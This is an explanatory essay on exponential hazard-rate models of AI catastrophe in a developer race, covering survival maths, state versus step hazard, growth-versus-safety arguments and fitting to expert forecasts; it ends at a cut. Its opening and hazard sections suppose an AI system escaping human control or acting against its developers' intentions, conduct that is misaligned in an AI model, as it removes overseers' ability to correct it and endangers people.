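# Does Racing Raise Catastrophic Risk? Exponential Hazard-Rate Models of a Dangerous Frontier Technology

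## Hazard rates, exponential danger and what a race is compared with

Exponential hazard-rate models describe a technology that becomes more dangerous the further its developers push it. Economists have recently used them to study artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies and states compete to build more capable systems, and a sufficiently capable system might escape human control. The models combine a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month or year, with a game between developers. The hazard rate starts low and grows exponentially. Each developer earns more by being ahead, but all of them lose everything if a catastrophe occurs. A modeller can then work out how far the developers go before they stop and how much risk they take along the way.

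Some of the people in the race have said they would rather go more slowly. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good for society but "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, expects powerful AI sooner than Hassabis does, and replied that he preferred Hassabis's timelines. The World Economic Forum's transcript also records his reason for not simply slowing down, which is that geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them is "very hard". He thought that he and Hassabis could sort out the competition between their own companies. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that on another panel that week, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause that every company and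 country joined, and he answered "I think so". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him adding that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use". By July he wanted a US watchdog able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the Davos remarks and model a game in which two developers, which can represent companies or states, advance a technology and each decide when to stop for good. The remarks may be an admission that racing raises catastrophic risk, but the size of that increase, and arguably the meaning of the claim, is undefined until someone specifies how the danger builds up and what the race is being compared with.

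### From a hazard rate to a probability

The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at moment t, given that none has happened yet. Similarly, few people die at age 90 because few live that long, but the death rate among those who do is high. Over a short time dt, the chance of catastrophe is about λ(t)·dt. Unlike a probability, a hazard rate has a unit and can exceed one. Authors in this literature use both months and years, and a hazard of 1 percent a month is twelve times a hazard of 1 percent a year.

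Survival, S(t), is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. To survive until t + dt, the world must first survive until t and then get through the short stretch that follows:

S(t + dt) = S(t) · (1 − λ(t)·dt)

So S falls at the rate λ(t)·S(t), which is the same as saying that the logarithm of S falls at the rate λ(t). The lecture notes *Key Functions in Survival Analysis* take the remaining step, which is to add up both sides from time 0, when survival is certain and log S is zero:

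log S(t) = −Λ(t), where Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

S(t) = e^(−Λ(t))

Λ is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the period. The catastrophe probability is whatever survival leaves over, 1 − e^(−Λ).

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an example with a constant hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard Λ is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the hazard in later months matters only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. Confusing the two numbers does little harm at low levels, but they diverge as the hazard rises. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and doubling it to 2.77 raises the chance to about 94 percent. Unlike probabilities, cumulative hazards from successive years can be added together, so it is easiest to work in Λ and convert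 to a probability once at the end.

### What exponential growth does to the sum

The exponential form gives the hazard a starting value and a constant proportional growth rate:

λ(t) = λ0·e^(κt)

Here λ0 is the risk level, the hazard rate at the start of the period, and κ is the hazard growth rate. The hazard doubles every (ln 2)/κ years, so yearly doubling means κ ≈ 0.693, and κ = 0.1 means a doubling about every seven years. To get the cumulative hazard, pull the constant λ0 out of the integral and use the fact that e^(κs)/κ has e^(κs) as its derivative:

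Λ(t) = λ0 ∫₀ᵗ e^(κs) ds

Λ(t) = λ0 · (e^(κt)/κ − e^0/κ)

Λ(t) = (λ0/κ) · (e^(κt) − 1)

With κ equal to zero the last line would divide by zero, but the integral is then just λ0·t, the flat case.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every year. After five years e^(κt) is 32, so the cumulative hazard Λ is (0.01/0.693) × 31 ≈ 0.447, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.447), or about 36 percent. If the hazard had stayed at 1 percent, Λ would be 0.05 and the probability 4.9 percent.

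| Year | Hazard rate at start of year | Cumulative hazard added in the year | Catastrophe probability by year's end | The same with a flat 1 percent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.014 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.029 | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.058 | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.115 | 19.5% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.231 | 36.1% | 4.9% |

The fifth year adds 0.231 to the cumulative hazard, more than the 0.216 added by the previous four years combined. When the hazard rate doubles yearly, each year adds slightly more cumulative hazard than all earlier years combined, because year n adds (λ0/κ)·2^(n−1) and the years before it add (λ0/κ)·(2^(n−1) − 1).

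In such a model, a record without catastrophes is weak reassurance. Four years into the example, the probability that no catastrophe has occurred is still about four in five, but the coming year carries more danger than the first four combined. The risk also depends heavily on when development stops. Stopping after four years instead of five roughly halves the probability of catastrophe, and a model of a race that gets the stopping date wrong by one doubling time will misstate the cumulative hazard by a factor of about two.

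Errors in the two parameters also have different effects. Halving the risk level λ0 in the example lowers the five-year probability from 36 to 20 percent. Halving the growth rate κ instead, so that the hazard doubles every two years, lowers it to under 13 percent. The gap widens over longer periods because λ0 only multiplies the total hazard, while κ is in the exponent.

A negative κ describes a hazard that falls over time, perhaps because protection improves faster than the danger grows. The term e^(κt) then shrinks towards zero, and the cumulative hazard never rises above λ0/|κ|. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves yearly, the total over all future time is only 0.0144, which leaves a chance of more than 98 percent that the catastrophe never comes. Textbook survival models exclude this case. Stanford University's *Survival analysis* requires a hazard to add up to infinity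 over time, which makes the event certain to happen eventually. That is reasonable for the death of a person or the failure of a machine, but it would rule out in advance the possibility that a catastrophe never happens. Even a small constant hazard adds up to infinity if it lasts forever, so permanent safety requires the hazard either to stop or to fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

### Where the tools come from

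The exponential hazard began as a law of human mortality. In June 1825 the London actuary Benjamin Gompertz, in *On the nature of the function*, looked for a formula that would help to price annuities. He supposed that in each small interval of life a man loses an equal proportion of his remaining power to resist destruction. The intensity of mortality at age x is then a·q^x, or λ0·e^(κt) in modern notation. Gompertz thought the formula deserved attention because it matched published life tables over a long stretch of life, not because of this derivation, and he admitted that he had got the hypothesis from the tables.

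The law has held up well within its range. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, describes comparisons of national populations as different as India in 1900 and Sweden in 1949. In all of them, the death rate after mid-life doubled about every eight years. He also reports that Australian prisoners in Japanese camps in 1945 died at much higher rates than civilians in Australia, yet on a logarithmic scale the two sets of death rates rose with age along parallel lines. In the model's terms, the camps raised λ0, the level of the hazard, without changing κ, its growth rate with age.

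The exponential fails at very old ages. Gompertz saw that in one table about a quarter of the survivors died each year from age 92 onwards, with no further rise. An exponential that fits the middle of a curve can therefore be wrong at the end, where a rising hazard adds the most risk. Actuaries can discover such a failure by counting deaths. Nobody has a comparable table of technological catastrophes, so the exponential form in a model of AI is an assumption that can't be checked against data as it could be for annuities.

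Economists have also used hazard rates in two other areas, environmental economics and patent races. Gan cites Cropper (1976) and Clarke and Reed (1994) as early environmental models in which the probability of a catastrophe depends on a stock, such as accumulated pollution, controlled by a single planner with no rivals. Patent-race models do include rivals, but their hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a firm makes the discovery, which the firm spends money to raise. Fudenberg and Koh credit Loury (1979), among others, with relating market structure to the speed of research through a single investment choice, and Reinganum (1982) with letting firms commit to a research plan that varies over time. Fudenberg and Koh's own game keeps the rivalry but replaces each firm's hazard of winning with a shared hazard of disaster, so it explains how far the players go rather than who gets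 there first.

### Discounting and equilibrium

To include a hazard in a developer's calculations, a model needs a discount rate, r, which specifies how much the developer cares about the future. A payoff that arrives s years from now is weighted by e^(−rs), so at 5 percent a year a dollar five years off is worth 78 cents today. The developer collects that dollar only if no catastrophe happens first, so Fudenberg and Koh also multiply by the probability of survival, which gives a total weight of e^(−rs − Λ(s)). Under the example's doubling hazard, the probability of survival to year five is 64 percent, and the same dollar is worth about 50 cents. The hazard works like an extra discount rate that rises as development goes on. The catastrophe therefore counts only as the developer's lost profit, and harm to everyone else is left out unless the modeller adds it.

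An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each developer, such that no developer could do better by changing only its own plan. Fudenberg and Koh use a stricter version, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each plan must remain the best choice from every point the race could reach. A developer therefore cannot deter a rival with a threat that it would not want to carry out when the time came.

An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Both may prefer an outcome that neither can bring about alone, which is roughly how the two executives described their position at Davos. A game can also have several equilibria, in which case the theory gives a range for the risk of the race rather than a single number.

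### Three comparisons

The claim that racing raises the risk is incomplete without specifying what racing is compared with. At least three comparisons are possible, and a model can support the claim under one and refute it under another.

One benchmark is the coordinated stop, the point at which two developers would stop if they chose a common date to maximise their joint payoff. Hassabis's pause that everyone joins is close to this. In a race, the technology goes further than the coordinated stop because the developers cannot make a binding agreement, and the distance between the two stopping points measures how much further. The coordinated stop still carries some risk, because the pair will accept a hazard as long as their own profit from going further outweighs it. People who would suffer the catastrophe without sharing the profits would presumably want an earlier stop.

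The claim that racing raises catastrophic risk may also mean that two developers run more risk than one would. Fudenberg and Koh prove a related result for a race in which each developer sees immediately when the other stops. In every equilibrium, the frontier (the capability of the most advanced developer) goes at least as far as it would under a monopolist, meaning a developer whose rival never advances from its starting point. The proof assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which a developer's own next step raises its profit.

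"At least as far" allows a tie, which occurs if a rival's progress cuts a developer's profit by the same percentage whatever the developer's own capability. One more step then brings the same percentage gain whether the rival is advanced or idle, so the race ends exactly where the monopolist would have stopped. Two coordinating developers would generally stop sooner, because each would count the loss its progress inflicts on the other. This race therefore adds risk relative to the coordinated stop, but none relative to a single developer.

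The remaining comparison is with a slower pace, which Hassabis wished for in his session with Amodei. This comparison is ambiguous, as the five-year example shows, because the two paces can be compared after the same number of years or at the same level of capability. Suppose the hazard doubles with each of five steps in capability, from 1 percent a year to 32 percent, and developers take two years over each step instead of one. After five years the probability of catastrophe is under 13 percent, against 36 percent at the faster pace, but the technology has advanced only half as far. All five steps take ten years, and by then the probability is 59 percent, because the world has spent twice as long at every level of hazard.

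That result assumes state hazard, which is danger that accrues for each month spent at a given capability. With step hazard, which accrues for each unit of capability gained, the slower climb would end at the same 36 percent as the fast one. Gan makes the general point that slowing AI down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A slower pace therefore lowers the risk over the whole climb only if something in the added time reduces the hazard itself, and safety research is the usual candidate.

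## Choosing what drives the hazard: time, capability or the pace of progress

Before estimating a hazard rate, a modeller has to decide what drives it. The hazard could rise with calendar time, with frontier capability, with the pace of progress, or with how far capability is ahead of safety. The choice is easy to miss because all four can produce the same curve λ(t) along any single path of development. But they give different predictions for what would have happened at a different speed, and claims about racing depend on that comparison.

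A hazard that depends only on the date describes danger that spreads regardless of what the leading developers do, such as know-how leaking to careless users. A modeller can accidentally make this assumption by writing the hazard as λ0·e^(κt) and holding κ fixed while varying the pace of development.

State hazard ties the danger to capability, because an AI system already in use might act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard ties it to the advance itself, for example to training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan takes the distinction from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and puts both kinds into one formula:

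λ = (h + k × speed) · e^(−M)

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. Both h and k may vary with capability. M is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that adding 0.69 (ln 2) halves the hazard at every later level of capability. Including M makes the danger depend on how far capability is ahead of safety. Some racing games use a more extreme version, with no danger until capability passes a safety threshold.

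| What drives the hazard | Cumulative hazard if the same climb takes twice as long |
|---|---|
| The calendar | Doubles if the hazard is flat, more than doubles if it is growing |
| Capability (state hazard) | Doubles |
| Steps forward (step hazard) | Stays the same |
| Capability's lead over safety | Rises or falls, depending on how fast safety knowledge grows |

### Speed without rivals

Suppose a single developer crosses a fixed range of capability, from 0 to 1, at constant speed in T months. Its speed is 1/T. Let h and k be constant, and let safety knowledge grow by σ every month regardless of the pace of development. The hazard in month t is then

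λ(t) = (h + k/T) · e^(−σt)

The bracket does not change with t, so it comes out of the integral:

Λ = (h + k/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) dt

Λ = (h + k/T) · (1 − e^(−σT))/σ

The last factor converts the length of the climb into months of unprotected exposure. In Gan's scenario, σ is 0.086 a month, so each month of safety research removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. A climb of 18 months then counts as 9.2 unprotected months, and a climb of 36 months as only 11.1, because safety knowledge has removed most of the hazard before the extra months begin. Doubling the duration adds about a fifth to the exposure and halves the step hazard in each month.

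Whether the slower climb lowers the cumulative hazard depends on the mix of state and step hazards. In a step-heavy case, with h = 0.02 and k = 1, the cumulative hazard is (0.02 + 1/18) × 9.2 ≈ 0.69 for the 18-month climb and 0.53 for the 36-month climb. In a state-heavy case, with h = 0.05 and k = 0.2, it rises from 0.56 for the 18-month climb to 0.62 for the 36-month climb.

| Case | Catastrophe probability, 18 months | Catastrophe probability, 36 months |
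|---|---|---|
| Step-heavy, σ = 0.086 | 50% | 41% |
| State-heavy, σ = 0.086 | 43% | 46% |
| Step-heavy, no safety learning | 74% | 82% |
| State-heavy, no safety learning | 67% | 86% |

So the same delay, with equally productive safety research, lowers the risk in one case and raises it in the other. The outcome depends on the ratio k/h, the number of months of state hazard that would equal the step hazard of the whole climb, before any protection. Doubling the climb from 18 to 36 months lowers the risk only if this ratio is above a break-even value of just under ten. The ratio is 4 in the state-heavy case and 50 in the other. In the state-heavy case, no slowdown from 18 months lowers the risk, which peaks at about 46 percent for a four-year climb and then falls only to 44 percent, however long the developer takes.

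Without safety learning, Λ reduces to hT + k, and slowing down can only add risk. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that slowing down has the same effect with safety learning if there is no step hazard and the state hazard is flat. The hazard on any given date is then the same at every speed, and a slower developer is exposed to it for longer.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. Some of it may come only from studying more advanced systems. If all of it did, so that M grew by m per unit of capability, the cumulative hazard would be (hT + k)(1 − e^(−m))/m, which rises with T. People who agree on h and k can therefore still disagree about whether slowing down is safer, if some expect researchers to learn from extra time and others expect them to learn mainly from better models.

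A constant h leaves out one reason for slowing down early. If state hazard rises with capability, extra months near the start add little risk, and the knowledge gained in them reduces the risk in the more dangerous period ahead. In Gan's calculation, a month's pause adds one month of the current state hazard, w. It also adds an amount m of knowledge, which removes roughly that fraction of the cumulative hazard still ahead, A. The net saving is mA − w. At the start of his 18-month scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. It turns negative just before month 16, when the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. These magnitudes depend on forecasters' judgements, but the timing follows from any hazard that is steep enough near the end.

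The best time to pause can depend on whether safety research becomes more productive as systems improve and whether early knowledge carries over to later systems. When Gan assumes that the yield of safety research triples over the climb in capability and that half of the early knowledge fades, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.

The other complication is that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the developer resumes with more of it and crosses the later levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer then spends less time at the dangerous levels. That result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If step hazard rises more than proportionally, the faster progress after a pause could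 increase the risk.

### The case that faster growth is safer

The strongest argument against slowing down starts from state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first let the hazard depend only on the level of technology, A. The time spent at each level is one divided by the speed there, so they can add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of dates:

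Λ = ∫ λ(A) / speed(A) dA

Speed is in the denominator, so going faster through any range of technology lowers the cumulative hazard, even where the hazard is rising. Danger would grow faster during the acceleration, but those dangers lay ahead anyway, and people would be exposed to them for less time. Stopping for good is the worst option, because the hazard then never ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but civilisation would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

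There is an escape clause. If the hazard never falls towards zero fast enough, catastrophe is certain at the old speed, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect safety later, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in wealth. Society could consume everything its technology allows, A, but it keeps only a share x and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

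λ = (a constant) · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

A positive α means technology on its own makes the world more dangerous. The condition β > α means a society could lower the hazard by holding its consumption fixed and putting all further growth into safety. With β above 1, safety spending has diminishing returns.

While people are poor, they keep x at 1, and the hazard grows exponentially at α times the growth rate of technology. As they get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so they sacrifice a growing share and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the model, the hazard falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the standard measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. At γ = 1 each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of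 well-being, while above 1 well-being has a ceiling.

In their illustrative simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows at 2 percent a year, and the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and peaks after about 25 years. The chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. A sudden leap that puts technology ten years ahead removes (0.001/0.02)(e^(0.2) − 1) ≈ 0.011 from the cumulative hazard and raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

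Step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, weakens the argument. They make the hazard proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Adding it up over levels of technology again divides by speed, so the total is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. If ζ is 1, as for the step hazard in Gan's formula, speed has no effect. If ζ is above 1, going faster raises the total, and at ζ = 2, doubling speed over the same range of technology doubles the cumulative hazard. A ζ above 1 would make sense if simultaneous experiments interact, or if haste leaves less time to check each one.

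Speed looks better again when policy responds optimally. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). Faster progress prompts more spending on safety, and in this model one sacrifice covers every experiment under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption fits wastewater monitoring for new pandemics but not safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

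In a revision under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may well be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, treats this as a general argument against slowing down. But it also quotes the revision's exception, that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. And even if the risk-minimising rate is positive, the current rate could be above it.

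### Where that argument is weakest

The result applies when all technologies accelerate together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which only one does. Suppose the hazard is A multiplied by a safety factor that falls with calendar time as (1 + t)^(−2). If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If A alone speeds up, so that it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. An AI race is arguably closer to this case than to balanced growth, since developers are accelerating one technology while regulators and courts continue at their own pace. Safety research fits this case less clearly, because better AI may speed it up too.

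The philosopher David Thorstad raised another objection, to an earlier version of the model in which consumption drives the risk, according to Riley Harris's summary of his paper. Thorstad thinks the worst dangers plausibly come from technology, in which case a richer society has no strong reason to become safer. The 2024 model ties the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it survives his criticism.

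Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result still depends on a planner who weighs consumption against safety for everyone. They concede that bad policy could overturn it, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that the world's actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could stop humanity from making the safety effort at all, which is the most important qualification for a race. Two rich rivals can still underspend on safety if each fears falling behind.

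Under pure state hazard, a higher peak in the danger makes speed more valuable to anyone who is going over the peak anyway. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected the opposite, that speeding through stops making sense if the peak is high enough. That concern works better as an argument for stopping before the peak. If the hazard stayed at today's simulated 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 430 years to accumulate as much hazard as the growing path does over all time. Growth therefore carries less risk over an unlimited horizon, but someone who cares mostly about the next century could reasonably prefer to wait.

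### How much risk growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which speed minimises risk, but a society might accept some risk in exchange for prosperity. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much. In the 2023 working paper of that article, his simplest model has society use advanced AI for n years. Consumption per person grows by a factor of e^(gn), survival has probability e^(−λn) with a constant λ, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption c forever. If u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings, one more year of AI costs λ·u(c) in expected loss and brings a gain of g·c·u′(c). The two balance when

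u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/λ

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, based on a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and annual consumption of about $40,000. The multiple rises as people get richer, and once it reaches g/λ, society should stop using the AI.

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year at a hazard of 1 percent a year, so g/λ is 10. With γ = 1, the multiple climbs from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance. If the hazard is instead 2 percent a year, g/λ is 5, which is below the starting multiple of 6, so society should not start.

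Jones also considers a single gamble at the moment of adoption. The highest acceptable risk is then about 35 percent with γ close to 1, but 4.9 percent with γ = 2 and 1.9 percent with γ = 3. Even infinite consumption raises the last two only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because well-being has a ceiling. If AI also halved ordinary mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, this would raise the 4.9 and 1.9 percent cutoffs to 29 and 26.5 percent, even without infinite consumption. Living longer and avoiding extinction are both gains in survival, so the ceiling on well-being does not reduce the value of one relative to the other.

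Jones calls his hazard values "completely made up", and doubling the hazard changes the model's result from 40 years of AI to none, which is a reason not to use the model to settle policy. He also notes that the model omits investment in safety, which could lower the hazard, so waiting may be better than either adopting AI or refusing it. The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject. Jones's planner, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, has no rivals.

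Jones's model assumes that speed itself has no effect on risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify it as a case of ζ = 1, in which each proportional gain brings the same danger however quickly it comes. All the risk comes from how far society goes, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that the hazard stays flat. If the hazard instead started at 1 percent and grew fairly gently, at κ = 0.1 a year (doubling every seven years), Jones's boldest society, with γ = 1, would stop when 6 + 0.1n equals 10·e^(−0.1n). That happens after 4.4 years instead of 40, at a risk of about 5 percent instead of 33.

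### Why an exponential, and what else it could be

The main argument for an exponential hazard is that its inputs compound. If danger is a power of technology, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, and technology grows by a steady percentage, then danger grows by a steady percentage too. Another route starts from a capability index F and makes the unprotected hazard proportional to e^(bF), as Gan roughly does along his full-speed path. If the frontier advances by v a month and safety knowledge grows by σ a month, the hazard growth rate is

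κ = bv − σ

Because κ depends on the pace of progress, v, a modeller should not treat it as a constant. Suppose the unprotected danger doubles every 12 months at the current pace, so bv = 0.058 a month, and σ = 0.086 a month. Then κ is about −0.028 a month, and the hazard halves roughly every two years. If the developers double their pace, bv becomes 0.116, κ becomes +0.030, and the hazard doubles roughly every two years. A faster pace also increases any step hazard, which raises the starting level λ0.

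Other shapes can look identical at first. In the table below, every hazard starts at 1 percent a year, and the three rising ones reach 2 percent after one year.

| Shape of the hazard | Hazard at year 5 | Catastrophe probability by year 5 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.03% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Constant | 1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Linear, rising one point a year | 6% | 16% | 45% |
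| S-shaped, levelling off at 8% | 7.3% | 19% | 45% |
| Doubles every year | 32% | 36% | Almost 100% |

A constant hazard suits a technology that has stopped changing, or a short period in which capability barely moves. It is a poor default for a race, because the frontier keeps advancing. A linear hazard is a better default. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the hazard rise linearly with the logarithm of consumption, so it also rises linearly over time if consumption grows at a constant percentage rate. The paper describes this as a conservative choice, and it still produces sharp warnings about extinction. A conclusion drawn from an exponential hazard is much stronger if it also holds under a linear one.

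Gompertz saw the hazard level off among the very old, and the same could happen here if a system eventually has every dangerous ability that matters. The effect of a ceiling on the hazard depends on when it takes effect. In the doubling example, the probability of catastrophe reaches 84 percent by year seven, so a ceiling that takes effect after that can lower the eventual probability by at most 16 points. A ceiling of 8 percent a year takes effect much earlier and more than halves the ten-year risk. For a game that ends after two or three doublings, an exponential hazard is probably adequate with or without a ceiling.

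The best precedent for a falling hazard is reliability growth in engineering. Engineers run a new machine until it fails, find the cause, fix the design and run it again. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported that the failure rate in such programmes falls as a power of the total hours of testing. If the power is 0.4, each tenfold increase in testing cuts the failure rate by about 60 percent. But a hazard that falls as t^(−0.4) still adds up to infinity over time, so permanent safety would require a power greater than 1.

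AI developers also test systems and repair faults, and the safety knowledge M in Gan's formula likewise lowers the hazard. But Duane's engineers were improving one design, while a racing developer keeps replacing the system under test with a more capable one. Duane's engineers also learned from failures they survived. AI developers can learn from minor incidents in the same way, so a falling hazard is more plausible if small failures come before a catastrophic one and share its causes.

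## Estimating the risk level and its growth rate

An exponential hazard model needs values for the risk level λ0 and the hazard growth rate κ. Gompertz could estimate his from mortality tables. For AI, modellers usually use forecasts of catastrophe instead, and two forecasts are enough to fix both parameters if each has a date.

### From two forecasts to two parameters

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent by year 2 and 10 percent by year 5. The first step is to turn each probability P into a cumulative hazard, using Λ = −ln(1 − P). This gives 0.01005 for year 2 and 0.10536 for year 5. Under an exponential hazard, each must equal (λ0/κ)(e^(κt) − 1) at its own date, so dividing one by the other removes λ0:

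(e^(5κ) − 1) / (e^(2κ) − 1) = 0.10536 / 0.01005 ≈ 10.48

The left side rises steadily with κ, so only one value fits, and trial and error finds it quickly. At κ = 0.6 the left side is 8.2 and at κ = 0.7 it is 10.5, so κ is about 0.70. Putting that back into the year-2 equation gives the risk level:

λ0 = κ × 0.01005 / (e^(2κ) − 1) ≈ 0.0023

The hazard starts at about 0.23 percent a year and doubles roughly every year. If that growth continues, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.88 by year 8, which implies a 59 percent probability of catastrophe by then.

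Comparing the ratio of the cumulative hazards, R, with the ratio of the dates, here 5/2, quickly shows the sign of κ. If the two ratios are equal, the hazard is flat. If R is higher, the hazard is growing, and if R is lower, it is falling. When the later date is exactly twice as far off as the earlier date t, κ = ln(R − 1)/t, so the fit needs no trial and error.

The fit is easy, but extrapolating from it is dangerous:

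| Forecast by year 2 | Forecast by year 5 | κ | λ0 (per year) | Implied by year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.23% | 59% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.39 | 0.33% | 17% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.66% | 32% |

Halving the second forecast cuts the year-8 probability from 59 to 17 percent. In the last row, the forecaster becomes more worried about the next two years and changes nothing else, yet the year-8 probability is much lower, because the smaller gap between the two forecasts implies slower growth. People tend to give round numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, so the same person could give any of the three rows' forecasts on different days. A third dated forecast is therefore valuable, because it can show whether the exponential fits.

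### What experts' dates imply

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the newest forecasts with three dates, which come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

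The median expert's answers for slow progress were 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. For rapid progress they were 1, 5 and 10 percent. Counting from mid-2026 to the end of each year named, the dates are 4.5, 24.5 and 74.5 years away, and the average hazard in each stretch is as follows:

| Period | Slow progress (per year) | Rapid progress (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.018% | 0.22% |
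| 2031 to 2050 | 0.046% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.020% | 0.11% |

In the slow scenario, the experts' answers for the first two dates give λ0 ≈ 0.015 percent a year and κ ≈ 0.07, so the hazard rate doubles about every ten years. Extending that curve to 2100 gives a 35 percent probability of catastrophe, while the experts' answer was 2 percent. In the rapid scenario, κ is about −0.007, so the hazard rate is almost flat. The curve then gives a 12.5 percent probability by 2100, close to the experts' answer of 10 percent.

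The panel's forecasts for a smaller disaster have the same shape. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and a one in two chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by 62 percent gives overall probabilities of roughly 15.5 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. The average hazard is 3.1 percent a year up to 2031, 5.1 percent from 2031 to 2035, and 4.0 percent after that. An exponentially growing hazard fitted to the first two dates would put the probability at 93 percent by 2050.

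So these experts don't seem to expect exponential growth over several decades. Some of them wrote that warning events would trigger protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Uncertainty about timing probably also makes their forecasts rise more gradually. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AI able to do most non-physical work would exist before 2100. If it does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance before 2039 and a 25 percent chance after 2065. Averaged over such a wide range of start dates, even a steep rise in risk looks gentle. None of this is evidence against exponential growth over two or three years, but a modeller shouldn't take κ from forecasts for 2050 and 2100 and use it for a race that ends in 2029.

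The median answers for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people, so the curve through them may match nobody's views. It would be better to fit λ0 and κ to each respondent separately and then look at the spread of the estimates.

Forecasts also account for how people will respond to the danger. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A racing model needs the hazard that developers would face if they kept going, because the model itself calculates when they stop. A forecast that already includes possible stops is therefore too low, and using it counts those stops twice. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent, which Gan uses, avoids this problem because it is conditional on full-speed development, though Gan describes it as a judgement in a worked example.

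### Surveys that cannot fix a growth rate

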